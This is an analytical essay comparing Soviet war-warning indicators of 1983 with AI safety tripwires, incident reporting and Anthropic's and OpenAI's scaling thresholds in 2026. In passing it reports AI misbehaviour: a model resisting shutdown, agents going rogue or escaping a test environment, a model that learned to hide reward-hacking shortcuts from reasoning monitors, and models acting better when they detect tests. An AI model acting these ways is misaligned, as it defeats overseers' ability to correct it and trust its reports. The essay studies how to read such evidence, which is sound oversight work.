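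Nobody can calculate *g* for the KGB in 1983. By the late 1980s it must have been well below 1, because RYaN reporting continued while the alarm faded. Residencies were still sending reports every two weeks in November 1991, weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. Another difficulty with 1983 is that *s* was rising too. New missiles were on their way to Europe, and the American president had announced a defence against Soviet ones, so reports to Moscow would have become more alarming even if *g* had been zero.

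### Demonstrations and incident counts in AI

AI researchers don't have to send anyone an alarming finding every two weeks, and they can publish how often a behaviour failed to appear. But a list could still partly confirm itself if one finding is repeated in many places. The o3 shutdown experiment might appear in a think tank's list of indicators, a government briefing and a dozen newspaper articles, but it would still be one experiment. In the loss-of-control framework by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, several studies that point to the same indicator are enough for the second warning level, so whoever sets the level has to check that the studies are separate experiments and don't just cite one another.

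Lists also influence which experiments people do. Once resisting shutdown is a recognised warning sign, researchers design tests to bring it out. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model can do it, but the number of successful demonstrations then depends partly on how hard people try. Suppose a model resists shutdown in one of every 1,000 attempts. A team that makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once, and a team that makes 10,000 is almost certain to. If both teams report only whether they saw the behaviour, the model will look more dangerous to the team that made more attempts. Reporting the rate avoids this problem, because extra attempts then just make the estimate more precise.

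Incident counts are harder to interpret, because nobody controls the conditions. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* A chart by publication date would show the total climbing into the autumn, although most of the events happened months earlier. OpenAI's agents may have behaved worse in May and June, or the company may have searched those months more thoroughly. The small number of later cases could mean that the agents improved, or that investigators had not finished.

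The next table shows, with invented figures, how a company's published cases could rise from 5 to 20 for three different reasons.

| Situation | Agent tasks | Serious misbehaviour per million tasks | Share found and published | Published cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| Better monitoring | 1 million | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| More use | 4 million | 20 | 25% | 20 |
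| Worse agents | 1 million | 80 | 25% | 20 |

With better monitoring, the danger has not grown and will probably shrink as the company fixes what it finds. With more use, each task is as safe as before, but total incidents quadruple. The agents themselves have become more dangerous only in the last row. OpenAI's 19 cases correspond to a figure in the last column, and readers can't tell from the total alone which row applies. The company could check by running the new monitoring system on logs from an earlier period. If it finds misbehaviour there at the same rate as it does now, the company has become better at catching misbehaviour and the agents have not become worse.

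The 19 cases are still real events that a company found in its own systems, which makes them much better evidence than facts an officer invented to satisfy Moscow. A single case can also be serious enough to matter whatever the total, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was.

New laws will make the counts harder to compare for a while. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act*, an article on the news site The Paypers. The number of official reports will probably rise in 2027 even if AI systems behave as they did in 2026. One event may appear in both states' records. To meet the 72-hour deadline, developers may also have to report some events before they know whether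 any harm was done.

Reporting duties could create a feedback loop in which worry about AI leads legislators to require reports, the reports raise the number of known incidents, and the higher number increases the worry. Someone using the loss-of-control framework might then move from level 2 to level 3 because "several real incidents" had come to light, even though the main change was in the law. The effect should fade if the rules stay the same, so a rise from 2027 to 2028 would be better evidence of growing danger than a rise from 2026 to 2027, provided that developers looked for incidents just as hard and customers used the systems just as much in both years.

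### Why organisations also miss warnings

Webb reviewed the psychology of reading indicators in 1969 and found that the systematic errors of people and organisations mostly protect old beliefs against new information. This seems to contradict Gordievsky. People interpret a new fact to fit what they already expect. If they can't, they collect other facts that agree with them or decide that the source was never reliable. They also get used to emergencies and start treating them as routine. Webb thought these habits were usually sensible, since next month generally resembles this one, but that they fail when conditions change quickly, which is when indicators are most valuable.

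Fischer cites a study that lists more than 80 indications and warnings of the German invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941. Stalin believed that Hitler would not attack without an ultimatum or while still fighting Britain, and he scrawled obscenities on a warning he received a week before the invasion. By one account, Soviet military intelligence was also watching the price of mutton in occupied Europe. Its chief reasoned that the Germans would need sheepskin coats for a winter in Russia, and that slaughtering the sheep would flood the market with cheap meat. The indicator gave no warning because Hitler expected to win by autumn and did not prepare for winter.

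The Advisory Board thought American intelligence made a similar mistake in 1984, when it firmly denied in two estimates that Soviet leaders saw a real danger of imminent conflict. The Board believed that the evidence did not justify such certainty and that the president had received assessments that understated the risk. Its judgment is part of the wider dispute about 1983.

Webb's argument is a weaker defence of RYaN than it first appears, because inertia preserves whatever an organisation already believes. In Washington, the existing belief was that Soviet alarm was mostly propaganda, so inertia would have led analysts to miss a real fear. At the KGB, the official belief since 1981 had been that the United States was preparing for nuclear war, so inertia would have kept the alarm going.

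Webb also put "distortion to please receiver" first in his list of organisational biases. He thought it did the most damage when a superior wanted a straight account but his subordinate thought he wanted something else. Andropov may have been such a superior, since his orders sounded much more certain than his private remarks to Mielke. A resident who sent frightening reports to please him could have been hiding the evidence Andropov most needed.

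An organisation can make both kinds of error at once. Suppose its analysts overlook 80% of the real signals because they don't expect them, and each round of reports then prompts another round 80% as large. The analysts initially report only a fifth of the real signals, but the repeated rounds multiply that number by five. The total number of reports then equals the number of real signals, so a count would not reveal that four out of five reports are echoes of earlier ones and that most of the real signals are missing.

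Webb drew on laboratory psychology and on stories from politics and diplomacy. He did not measure how often warning offices had overreacted or underreacted, so his review can't show which error is more common. It does suggest where to expect each one in AI. An institute that exists to study loss of control will tend to see scheming in an ambiguous log, while a team that has shipped ten harmless models will tend to see a bug. Both may get used to incidents, and the twentieth published case could receive less attention than the first even if it is much worse.

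## How tripwires change the behaviour of those being watched

An official who parked at the White House in 1983 lost nothing if a KGB officer counted his car. An AI developer whose model crosses a threshold may have to pay for better security, publish an awkward report or hold back a product. The developer therefore has a motive to influence the result, and it usually has the means, because it sets the threshold, runs the tests and chooses what to publish.

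Economists call the general problem *Goodhart's law*, after Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England. He observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. The law is usually shortened to say that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Suppose a government fines hospitals whenever a patient waits more than four hours. A hospital can avoid fines by hiring more doctors, or by leaving patients in the ambulances outside, where their wait is not yet counted.

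A developer facing a tripwire can make its model safer. The developer can also change the measure, move the threshold, delay or withhold the report, or sound an alarm that also helps its business. A team can do any of this without being dishonest, for example by picking, out of several reasonable tests, the one that its model passes.

Influencing a test in this way weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a fail. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of those and 5% of the safe ones. A model that passes then has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, and a model that fails has about a 67% chance. Now suppose developers get half of the flagged dangerous models through the test without making them safer. The chance of danger rises about fivefold, to 6%, for a model that passes, and falls to 50% for a model that fails. So a tripwire that developers can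 influence will tend to produce missed alarms, whereas the usual worry about RYaN is that it produced false ones.

### A limit based on predicting text

OpenAI proposed a new tripwire in November 2026, and a competitor soon pointed out how developers could get around it. The proposal concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain the model still is about that fragment. A perplexity of 4 means that it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

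On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5. The loss was about 0.99 for that model, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the losses were calculated with natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

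OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and argued that without shared rules, cautious developers would fall behind. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

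Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which the Japanese news site oaoage summarises in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for good results. Developers can change the loss figure by changing how they arrange the training or format the test. A limit on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be the more dangerous path.

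Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

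These figures are strong evidence against a limit on loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's version, which would add other measurements. Kaplan also works for a company that the limit would bind, and the scores come from that company's index. But he was surely right that developers would look for progress wherever the limit did not apply.

A further weakness is that companies assess themselves. Each measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how quickly two companies' figures fall but not the figures themselves. Kaplan suggested having outside evaluators work inside the companies, and he wanted several measures, including models' ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already given figures on how much of the company's research AI carries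 out, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. These figures would come under the same pressure if someone attached a limit to them. A developer close to a cap on AI-led research could have a person approve each experiment and then describe the work as led by humans.

### A model that stopped mentioning its shortcuts

Training also rewards a model for whatever the measure detects, so a model can learn to satisfy a measure without anyone at the company intending it. Google gave an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as shortcuts. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that only works on the examples used to check it.

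In one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Google reported that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who counted only the shortcuts the model discussed would have reported a large improvement and missed a growing share of the total.

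Google cites this as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The reasoning remains a useful indicator only as long as developers do not use it as a training target. A developer who reads a model's plan to cheat must therefore avoid the most direct way of training it to stop writing such plans, but can still find and fix the cause, such as tasks that reward cheating.

Models can also detect many tests and may behave better in them than elsewhere. A developer that retrains a model until it passes a fixed set of tests therefore risks teaching it to detect tests. New tests are better evidence, at least until the developer trains against them too.

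### Correction or escape

A developer can keep a tripwire's measure but change the response it triggers. Anthropic has done this most visibly, partly because it publishes its revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision proves little by itself, since a company might revise its policy because it has learned from its mistakes or because it keeps running into its own limits.

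The important change came in the first of the 2026 versions. Until then, the policy had what Semafor called a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless the company could be certain the model was safe. The new version allowed more flexible responses. A board member wrote that the company would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

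GovAI concluded that honesty about a company's constraints was better than promises it would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had broken no rule of its own, since it had warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But readers could easily overlook such a warning beside a promise to stop.

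One way to distinguish a correction from an escape is to ask whether the reason for the change was new. Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024 after discovering something new about the tripwire, that it could not measure the safety margin it had promised. The rivals it cited in 2026 already existed when it made the promise in 2023. Two things had changed by 2026. Few competitors had bound themselves in the same way, and the threshold was close, since in the same month Anthropic was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed the existing limit for AI research.

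The February 2026 change to the pause made the tripwire weaker as a way to stop anything, and it looks more like an escape than a correction, though Anthropic made it openly and gave its reasons. Other parts of the revision were improvements because they made the tripwire more informative. Anthropic added regular risk reports and rules for outside review, which gave outsiders much more to criticise, although GovAI noted that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

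### The threshold that Anthropic expected to meet

The new arrangement soon proved hard to apply to the research threshold. By 2026 Anthropic was running out of good ways to tell whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, because its models had become too capable for many of its tests. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) pointed out that the conclusion about AI research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were coarse and badly framed, and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. The argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it replaced the researchers.

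Between August and November, Anthropic described its position in six documents or versions. Zinner compared most of them, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) quoted the difference between the public and private August reports.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
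| August | Private version of the same report | The best estimate was just under 2 and probably too high, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor" |
| 26 October | Prospectus for selling shares | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Technical report on the model Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
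| 10 November | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold |

Anthropic based the final determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This does not contradict the previous day's report, which covered a single model. The second amendment also removed an earlier statement that no current model exceeded the threshold.

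Expectation is a sensible basis for an early warning. By the time a benchmark shows that progress has doubled, the research behind it is already months old, and Anthropic acknowledged that much of its evidence came from such "lagging indicators". A company that waited for proof could cross the threshold and build the next model before discovering that it had crossed. Anthropic declared early instead of using the slow measurement as an excuse to wait.

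Nobody outside Anthropic can check the forecast. Zinner noted that the company did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Without a date, critics will be unable to say whether the declaration was a false alarm if progress has not doubled by the end of 2027. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who did not follow the share offering could easily have missed the declaration.

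Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Its policy required it to stop or slow down only if it also had clear evidence of a lead over its competitors.

### What METR found inside the company

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic during this period. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

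Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on tasks with clearly specified goals about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or that other companies had tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. The second explanation would be another example of Goodhart's law, but METR could not determine which was right.

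The evaluators then asked how much of the acceleration came from AI. They ruled out faster growth in computing power and guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026. They gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times faster at their work. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still wait weeks for them to run, and all ten may fail. If the threshold had been based on employees' sense of their own speed, Anthropic would have passed it much earlier.

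Releasing only some models also changes the apparent trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone looking only at public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. That reading is much harder to defend once the scores of unreleased models are included. An outsider who waits for product launches therefore has old and incomplete data, even if the company has falsified nothing.

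METR also examined the August risk report and calculated, from figures in the private version, that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. It mattered only because Anthropic had set a threshold at 2, and the public wording placed the company below it. "Less than two" was accurate, but it left out the company's view that the true figure might be higher.

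Opinions differed on whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had done so with its models of 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the evaluators' later findings and thought Anthropic had probably crossed it by November. If Anthropic crossed it in July, the declaration came almost four months late. If not, the declaration may have come early, as a warning is meant to.

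### Evidence that the public cannot see

Readers cannot resolve this disagreement themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let the evaluators publish their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The redacted material includes forecasts for future models, the same kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its declaration five days later. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether they affected its findings, and it did both.

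Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, and said the details were also commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, and the redactions do not show which mattered more, because a company trying to slow a dangerous race would hide many of the same facts as one trying to stay ahead in it. METR commented only that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

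METR's earlier review of the August report, which dealt with misalignment, had a narrower basis, Anthropic's internal version alone. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Anthropic's safeguards and training reassured them much less. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

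Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, and it did neither, which is some evidence that it does not suppress bad news. The evidence would be stronger if the reviewers had not known about the veto while writing, because they could have softened sentences before anyone asked. They reported making only minor changes after the company's comments, and none to the conclusions.

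Even an honest report is less useful when it comes late. The August edition covered events up to 15 July, and the misalignment review appeared on 20 October, more than three months later. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought a month's delay before publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. If the pace of progress really has doubled, three months now bring as much progress as six used to. A fixed reporting schedule therefore becomes slower relative to model progress as the danger it is meant to detect gets closer.

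### Profit from alarm and profit from silence

Critics accuse AI companies both of exaggerating the danger and of hiding it. Those who allege exaggeration argue that a warning about a product's power also advertises it. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes a suggestive sequence in which Anthropic raised money at a valuation above OpenAI's, filed to go public, and then warned that the technology might be getting too dangerous to keep building. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it first promised to pause.

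The order in which warnings and investment occur is weaker evidence than it looks. More capable models make a company more valuable and also give it more reason to worry, so investment and warnings would rise together even if every warning were sincere. The critics would have a better case if they could show that warnings grew louder before each round of fundraising and quieter after it, while the models stayed much the same.

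What Anthropic told investors supports the opposite charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the prospectus mentioned the possible destruction of humanity only briefly and played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. By his account, Anthropic's core plan was to have AI build better AI, and it expected to lose to rivals if the plan failed. A company with such a plan has a reason to avoid setting off a tripwire on automated research.

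The November declaration fits neither charge very well. A company using alarm as advertising would probably not have disclosed it in an amendment to a legal filing without a press release, and one determined to stay silent would have kept its earlier statement that no model had crossed the line. The use of a legal filing suggests a more ordinary motive. Investors can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of its prospectus, so the company's lawyers had reason to want the determination included. This kind of legal duty may do more for honest reporting than a voluntary policy, because a company can be sued for staying silent when it is most tempted to.

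Grabo considered an expensive build-up of forces better evidence of intent than a gesture that took little effort, and the same reasoning applies to a company's warnings. A warning that involves a real sacrifice is stronger evidence of danger than one that brings in customers or investors, which the company might have issued anyway. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its test environment, and that this came "at a real competitive cost". If so, the pause is better evidence of concern than essays are, but without a figure for the cost, outsiders have only OpenAI's word. Anthropic's pause in late November is easier to observe, because customers can see that no new model has arrived. But it covers only general release, so the company can still use its newest models for its own research, where the acceleration is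 taking place.

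## Did the checklist bring war closer in 1983?

RYaN's critics believe it helped bring the Soviet Union close to launching nuclear weapons in November 1983, during NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise. There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared war that year and that some of their air units prepared to use nuclear weapons. Nobody has shown that RYaN caused either the fear or the preparations.

### The events of 1983

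| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March | President Reagan calls the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announces the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for defences against ballistic missiles |
| April–May | Three American aircraft-carrier groups rehearse all-out war in the Pacific, and navy planes make a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island |
| 1 September | A Soviet fighter shoots down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board |
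| October | A bomb destroys the US Marine barracks in Beirut; American troops invade Grenada |
| 2 November | Soviet air units in East Germany go on alert |
| 7–11 November | NATO holds Able Archer 83 |
| Late November | The first Pershing II missiles arrive in West Germany |

The Soviet air force shot down the airliner because it mistook it for a spy plane. An American intelligence history cited by the National Security Archive links the mistake to the navy flights that spring, which had left Soviet air defence determined not to tolerate another intrusion. Miles found that Russian memoirs and histories consistently treat the shootdown as the most dangerous episode since the Cuban missile crisis and do not mention Able Archer 83. But the Soviets had misidentified a single plane, which is much more like a false radar alarm than a misread checklist.

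Able Archer 83 was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff send each other messages about an imaginary war. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a series of manoeuvres that by the Soviet count involved 300,000 people. In the script, Soviet forces invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then attacked West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO replied with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities, then launched an all-out nuclear attack when the strikes failed to stop the advance.

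NATO held the exercise every year but changed parts of it in 1983. According to a British report of March 1984, quoted by the National Security Archive, NATO had substantially altered its procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years the imaginary forces had started at General Alert. This time, messages sent before the exercise moved them there in stages from normal readiness. Jones and colleagues note that some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. A Soviet officer listening in could have heard NATO going through the steps that would precede a real war.

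### What Soviet forces did

*End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989) is the most detailed account of the Soviet response. It is a memorandum by Leonard Perroots, who in 1983 ran intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe. According to Perroots, the Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany were on heightened alert by the evening of 2 November, with extra staff in their command posts around the clock. Each regiment had to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes to "destroy first-line enemy targets". If the order applied to every regiment, at least 108 aircraft were waiting. One squadron asked to fly without its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight problem. Perroots's analysts concluded that it was loading real weapons in a combination it had never carried.

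Marshal Kutakhov, the chief of the Soviet air forces, also put the 4th Air Army in Poland on alert. American signals intelligence reported that this included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that helicopters had carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The Soviets flew 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. They stopped all other military flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat.

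The State Department published Perroots's memorandum in February 2021, in a volume of its official history. After a court upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original, the department deleted the pages without notice, but copies remain available. Jones and Hoffman, in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, reported that the aircraft in East Germany were carrying nuclear bombs. But Perroots mentioned nuclear weapons only in connection with the units in Poland, and he wrote that those units were preparing to use the weapons, not that they had loaded them.

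It is less clear whether the alert extended beyond the air force. Viktor Yesin, who worked on medium-range missiles at the headquarters of the Soviet rocket forces, recalled in an interview years later that his forces had gone on "combat alert" and received news of the exercise every six to eight hours. The CIA's *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots* held that no other Soviet strategic forces had adopted such a posture. Yesin may have misremembered, or the Americans may have missed the alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that analysts had apparently assumed that any unit they had no information about was at normal readiness.

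The exercise's dates are also disputed. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) cites an American after-action report to reject the claim that the exercise ran from 2 to 11 November, although the British report gives those dates and Perroots remembered a start on 3 November. If it began on 7 November, the Soviet alert came five days before it and was not a reaction to the exercise itself. According to the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*, Miles argues that the alert had ended by then. That may be true of some units, but it does not fit the Advisory Board's dates for the halt in flying, or the armed fighters that an American satellite or aircraft photographed at an East German base on about 9 November. Soviet units could have been reacting to the messages NATO sent before the exercise, if NATO began sending them on 2 or 3 November.

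### Propaganda or a hair trigger

American intelligence officers first assessed the scare in a formal estimate in May 1984, six months after the exercise. They believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict. They thought the talk of war was mainly propaganda, meant to discredit American policy and encourage the peace movements that opposed the new missiles, and that each unusual Soviet action had its own military or political purpose. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the estimate, later described the Soviets as "just rattling their pots and pans".

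There was a real propaganda campaign against the missiles, so this was a reasonable hypothesis. The estimate's argument about Able Archer 83 was much weaker. The analysts reasoned that because Moscow had confined the alert to selected air units, it could not have thought a NATO attack possible. The limited alert is good evidence that Soviet leaders did not expect war that week, but it does little to show that they had ruled it out. Arming a few squadrons is a fairly small precaution, and a government might well take it even if it thought an attack unlikely. Some intelligence officials later told the Advisory Board that they might have been watching a careful Soviet attempt to prepare its forces without raising tension.

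The analysts also admitted, deep in the text, that they had too little information about the Soviet leaders' state of mind and that the propaganda might reflect real worry. These doubts had little effect on their main conclusion.

In June 1984 William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent President Reagan a different assessment from his warning staff. It listed a "stunning array of indicators", including longer military service, more reservists called up, tractor factories converted to make tanks, and army trucks withheld from the harvest. Casey pointed out that these measures were very costly for the Soviet Union, which suggested that the Soviet concern was genuine. Grabo had reasoned similarly about expensive military build-ups. Reagan found the events "really scary". His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, was less convinced, and wondered why the Soviets had not raised such a serious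 fear through diplomatic channels. But Andropov had told the former American ambassador Averell Harriman in June 1983 that war could come through miscalculation.

Casey's indicators are better evidence of a long-term fear than of a crisis in November. The Soviet Union could have converted its tractor factories because it expected a dangerous decade, and the conversion would have taken much longer than a week.

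The Advisory Board reviewed the episode in 1990, after Perroots complained that the intelligence agencies had never treated it properly. It concluded that the United States may have "placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". It had little doubt that Able Archer had worried the Soviets, and thought that at least some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO strike. It was more cautious about Soviet military leaders, saying that they "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for an attack, but that the depth of their concern was "difficult to gauge".

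Much of the Board's criticism was about method. It wanted analysts to set out three explanations: that the Soviets were spreading propaganda, that factions in the Kremlin were exaggerating the threat for their own purposes, or that the leaders were really afraid. It also wanted them to estimate how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. The Board accepted that in 1984 a reasonable analyst might have thought propaganda or a Kremlin power struggle the most likely explanation. But wrongly dismissing real fear could have contributed to a nuclear war, a far greater harm than would have come from wrongly dismissing propaganda. This argument holds even if the sceptics are right about how frightened the Soviets were in 1983.

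### The sceptics' case

Miles considers the near-war a myth. He points out that the historians who draw most on Eastern European archives reject it most firmly, while those who accept it rely mainly on Western documents and Gordievsky. One sceptic, Mark Kramer, called Able Archer 83 a "non-crisis" in the title of a German essay. The sceptics accept that relations were tense, but deny that Soviet leaders ever thought the exercise was hiding an attack or considered striking first. The new documents did not change Miles's mind, and he restated his view in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) a month after the State Department released them.

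In *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, a Spanish study of the Stasi files, Colom Piella (2024) argues that RYaN began in 1979 as research into using computers for intelligence analysis, started operating only in 1984 and may never have worked fully. In October 1983, a month before the exercise, Kryuchkov reported that the KGB had not yet decided how to select or weigh its indicators, where to process them or who should lead the project. On this view, Soviet leaders were unlikely to base a pre-emptive strike on an unfinished system.

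He also quotes an East German military intelligence report of 7 November 1983, which described Able Archer as training for commanders and their staffs in carrying out nuclear strikes. According to the report, the imaginary escalation was part of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. This is some of the best evidence for the sceptics, because it was written in the week of the exercise by people whose job was to notice an attack. It shows that at least one Warsaw Pact service understood what it was watching, though not that everyone in Moscow agreed.

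The sceptics are less persuasive when they rely on Able Archer 83's absence from Soviet memoirs and minutes. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former head of the Soviet General Staff, told an interviewer in 1990 that he did not remember "Able Archer 83", but he did remember Autumn Forge, the series it belonged to, as one of NATO's most dangerous exercises. Soviet officers generally used the name Autumn Forge, so a memoir that omits Able Archer may refer to it by that name instead. The published Politburo minutes do not mention either exercise, but Andropov was seriously ill and conducting much of his business from a hospital bed.

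Perroots's memorandum is also hard to reconcile with Miles's claim that the Warsaw Pact made "sanguine observations" of the exercise. Colom Piella concedes that nobody has satisfactorily explained that week's military movements, and maintains only that RYaN does not explain them.

### Whether Soviet leaders were afraid

Soviet leaders were worried about nuclear war and said so in private as well as in public. In October 1983 the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, told a closed meeting of Warsaw Pact ministers that the Pershing II was a weapon for a "decapitation strike", an attack meant to kill the leadership before it could respond. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party's defence department, recalled that he and his colleagues thought of the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. Such precautions are hard to explain as propaganda, because the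 West was not supposed to see them.

Other evidence is weaker than it looks. On 19 November Ustinov wrote in the newspaper *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real preparations for aggression. In February 1984 a confidential General Staff journal made the same point in an analysis of the 1983 exercises. The article is more credible because it was not meant for Western readers. But it opened by repeating the minister's words, and its author had a strong incentive to agree with him, so it adds little independent evidence.

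There is little evidence that Soviet officials believed war was about to start, as distinct from fearing that it might come. Akhromeyev felt no immediate threat of war in 1983. Andrian Danilevich, a senior military strategist, remembered "frightening situations" that year but no sense in the General Staff that an attack was imminent. Gelii Batenin, who worked for Akhromeyev, recalled the greatest tension since 1962, but he too remembered no fear of imminent war. Retired officers may not like to admit that they panicked, but these men spoke frankly about other embarrassing subjects, including Soviet plans to strike first.

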